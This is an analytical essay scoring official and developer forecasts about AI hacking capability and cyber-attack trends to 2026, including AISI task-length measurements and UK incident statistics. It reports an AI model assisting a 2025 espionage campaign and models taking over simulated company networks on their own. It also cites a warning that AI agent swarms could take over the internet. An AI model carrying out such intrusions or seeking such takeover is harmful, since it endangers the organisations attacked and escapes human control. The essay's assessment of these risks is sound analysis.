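The forecasts that can be scored have mostly done well, but two of them are supported by the same evidence about open models and resold access, so they are not separate successes. Only one of the four "almost certain" forecasts in the table can be scored. Analysts can be almost certain of a "divide", for example, because nearly any outcome would count as one.

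The NCSC's January 2024 forecasts also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in the period. AI models that reason step by step appeared in late 2024, and if these count as a breakthrough, the analysts could use the assumption to excuse any forecast that turned out too low. They were right to state the assumption, but it would have been more useful if they had said what kind of model would count as a breakthrough.

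The analysts also proposed a poor test of their main forecast. They wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. But attacks can also rise because of a war, a new criminal gang or one badly flawed product. If a rise showed that attackers were using AI well, a fall should suggest that they weren't, and the analysts would probably have resisted that conclusion.

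The NCSC's newer forecasts are only slightly easier to check. Constantin reports that in November 2026 the agency judged it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028. This forecast would be easier to check if we knew how many operations a year count as routine.

### Capability has grown faster than officials expected

When the NCSC's forecasts of AI's abilities have been wrong, they have been too low. In January 2024, it expected AI to give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" over two years in lateral movement (moving from one machine to others on the same network), and to give unskilled attackers none. If Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign is broadly right, Claude was by then mapping networks and trying stolen passwords for skilled attackers, so the forecast for them was too low.

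The analysts also changed their minds about where AI would matter most. The January 2024 report said AI would "primarily" help with social engineering, or tricking people into giving attackers access. That forecast was defensible. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) cites a test by Hoxhunt, a company that sells anti-phishing training, in which AI-written phishing emails were 31% less effective than those of human experts in 2023 but 24% more effective by March 2025. In May 2025, the NCSC said that the most significant development would come from finding and exploiting flaws in software. By the end of 2026, that looked like the better forecast.

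The forecast about fully automated attacks is harder to judge. The NCSC called "the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period to 2027, and said without hedging that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network by itself, and in December two OpenAI models did the same on a harder one. If "development" means that such an attack is technically possible, that was probably true by December, though neither network had human defenders. If it means that criminals or spies have carried one out, there was still no well-documented public case.

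"Unlikely" means about 25–35%, so an event the analysts called unlikely can happen without proving them wrong. At 30%, their Brier score would be 0.49 if fully automated attacks arrived and 0.09 if they didn't. A reader would need many more forecasts to tell bad luck from bad judgement. But the statement about skilled attackers is unqualified, so a single documented counterexample would refute it.

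### AISI's measure of task length

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete. The tests are narrow tasks that each require the model to find and exploit a weakness. AISI staff timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They run each model on all the tasks and calculate the task length it can complete with 80% reliability, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

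The testers limit every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so they can compare old models with new ones. The limit makes all the models look weaker than they are, because they do better with more tokens.

AISI then fits a curve on which task length doubles at a constant rate. If the best models can complete tasks of length L now, and the doubling time is d months, then after t months:

task length = L × 2^(t/d)

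In November 2025, AISI estimated that task length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one, so a forecast based on the November estimate could be badly wrong.

Even the faster trend underestimated the next models. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025 and announced Mythos Preview a little over six months later. If Sonnet 4.5 was typical of the best models of its time, the eight-month trend would have raised the 16 minutes to about 28, and the 4.7-month trend to about 40. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them, and at the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit.

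These results don't allow a precise new estimate. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests can't measure the limit of a model that completes them all. There are also only six tasks, and AISI had timed few people on them. Leaving out any one model kept the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check covers only the models used in the calculation, so it couldn't have predicted Mythos Preview's performance.

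The faster rate has some outside support. AISI calculates that results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. METR uses different tasks, so the two organisations are unlikely to have made the same mistake in choosing them. They could still share a more basic problem, which is that some tasks that take people a long time are easy for AI.

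AISI said its curve was "not a future prediction", so it didn't make a forecast that failed. But ministers and companies use such trends to plan, and anyone who did would have underestimated AI capability. The missile estimates, by contrast, were too high. One reason may be that AISI was extending a trend in measurements of actual models, while the missile analysts were guessing about factories they couldn't see.

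### Attacks have not kept pace

Forecasts of harm have a different record. The NCSC expected the volume and impact of attacks to rise from early 2024, but the counts in its reviews for 2024 to 2026 show no clear trend. The NCSC, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* and Constantin reported these counts.

| Year to the end of August | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|
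| 2024 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

Serious incidents had more than doubled by late 2025, so the forecast seemed to be coming true. A year later, they had fallen by 61%, even though models had become far better at hacking. The fall doesn't show that AI made attacks rarer, because a few large campaigns can change a count of this size, and there might have been even fewer incidents without AI.

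The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, separately counts the cyber incidents that organisations report to it. Martin (2026), in *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*, found that the ICO logged 1,371 cyber incidents from July to September 2026, the most in any quarter. But the previous quarterly record was set in 2023, which also still held the annual record. By this measure, attacks did not rise above their 2023 level in either of the two years the NCSC's first report covered.

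In January 2024, the NCSC announced its report with a headline that the global ransomware threat was "expected to rise with AI", a firmer claim than the report's own "will likely contribute". The ICO's ransomware figures then fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 752 in 2024 and 620 in 2025, with 321 in the first nine months of 2026. The fall may partly reflect how incidents are classified, because many gangs now steal data and threaten to publish it without encrypting anything, and it is unclear whether the ICO counts this as ransomware. The security company Sophos told Martin that gangs had named about 350 British organisations on their websites in 2026, roughly 50% more than the year before, though criminals write these lists and leave out victims who pay quickly.

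Better hacking tools needn't cause a matching rise in break-ins. According to figures from the telecoms company Verizon, reported by Clyde & Co, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches and through stolen passwords in 13%. The median time to fix a flaw fully was 43 days. Suppose attackers need five days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. An organisation that takes 43 days to fix it is then exposed for 38 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 42 days, about 11% more. AI may matter more by letting the same criminals attack more organisations at once, or by finding flaws that nobody has disclosed.

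Unlike its forecasts of capability, the NCSC's forecasts of harm have tended to be too early. The error isn't large, and it is forgivable in an agency whose job is to get people to prepare. But a reader who judged the agency only on its capability forecasts would conclude that it understates the danger, and might then adjust its forecasts of harm upward. The record up to the summer of 2026 doesn't justify that adjustment.

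### Did the "months" warning come true?

In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Martin reported that on 3 November British officials could point to a surge in software fixes but not yet to a matching rise in exploitation. That day, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

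Some security companies were already seeing the rise. In a Reuters survey of 16 cyber security, technology and insurance firms about October, published in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), most reported large increases in breaches, and many put the rise at 30–100%. Cisco's count was more than double its 2026 average. On 29 October, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Later in November, the NCSC itself reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

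The survey is good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence of how much. Counts of calls for help can exaggerate a surge when firms are full, because a victim that Sygnia turns away will call another firm, and both may count it. Most of these firms also sell protection against hackers and gain from alarming news, so their most informative answers are those that go against their interests. Sophos and Huntress both said that their incident counts were no higher than a year earlier. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level.

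Other official figures fit a rise that began in the summer. NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026) reports that New Zealand, whose agency signed the June warning, had its busiest quarter in two years from July to September. That implies a quarter at least as busy in 2024, when AI agents could do very little. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions used AI, and Canada's government has said that AI attacks hit its systems (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). Neither statement shows that the attacks would have failed without AI.

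The June warning soon proved correct if it meant that AI-assisted attacks would become noticeably more common within months. If it meant that AI would transform hacking by the end of the year, no one can tell whether it was right, because the agencies didn't say what would count as a transformation. The agencies deserve some credit for the timing, but less than they would for a numerical forecast.

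Events in the autumn also showed that officials can be slow to detect harm. Five days after Sygnia had run out of staff, they were still saying that exploitation had not risen. Victims take time to discover and report a break-in, and the annual figures Horne presented stopped at the end of August. An official statement that attacks have not increased may therefore be accurate about the agency's data but a few months out of date.

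### The developers' own forecasts

AI developers usually predict more clearly defined events than agencies do, but they seldom give probabilities. The forecasts people remember are the most dramatic ones, so they aren't a representative sample.

Some forecasts by AI company leaders were plainly too early. In March 2024, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In autumn 2025, a leading model could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, under AISI's token limit. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its code in the second quarter of 2026, and few other companies are likely to have used AI as heavily.

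Other forecasts did well. In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". In November 2026, an Anthropic model found results in lattice cryptography that clearly qualify, since they were new and a computer has checked the proofs.

OpenAI also made a useful forecast about hacking. In December 2025, it reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its internal risk scale, at which a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of serious flaws. Two months later, it began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High". OpenAI was assessing its own model and applied the label as a precaution. But AISI later found that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, took over a simulated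 company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives the forecast some independent support.

OpenAI's December 2025 warning about hacking ability was closer to what happened than AISI's trend line from the month before. OpenAI may have had better information, because it could already see how its next models were doing. Developers have been less reliable about how soon AI will outperform people in general or take over their work. The forecasts covered here that were wrong all predicted too much too soon. Predictions of rapid progress also appeal to investors, but four or five forecasts are too few to show that this was the reason for the errors.

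Amodei warned that AI could soon lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet. The warning's deadline is September 2027, but it will be hard to tell even then whether he was right. He said that AI could be capable of a takeover, so a working internet wouldn't prove him wrong, and nobody can safely test whether AI is capable of one.
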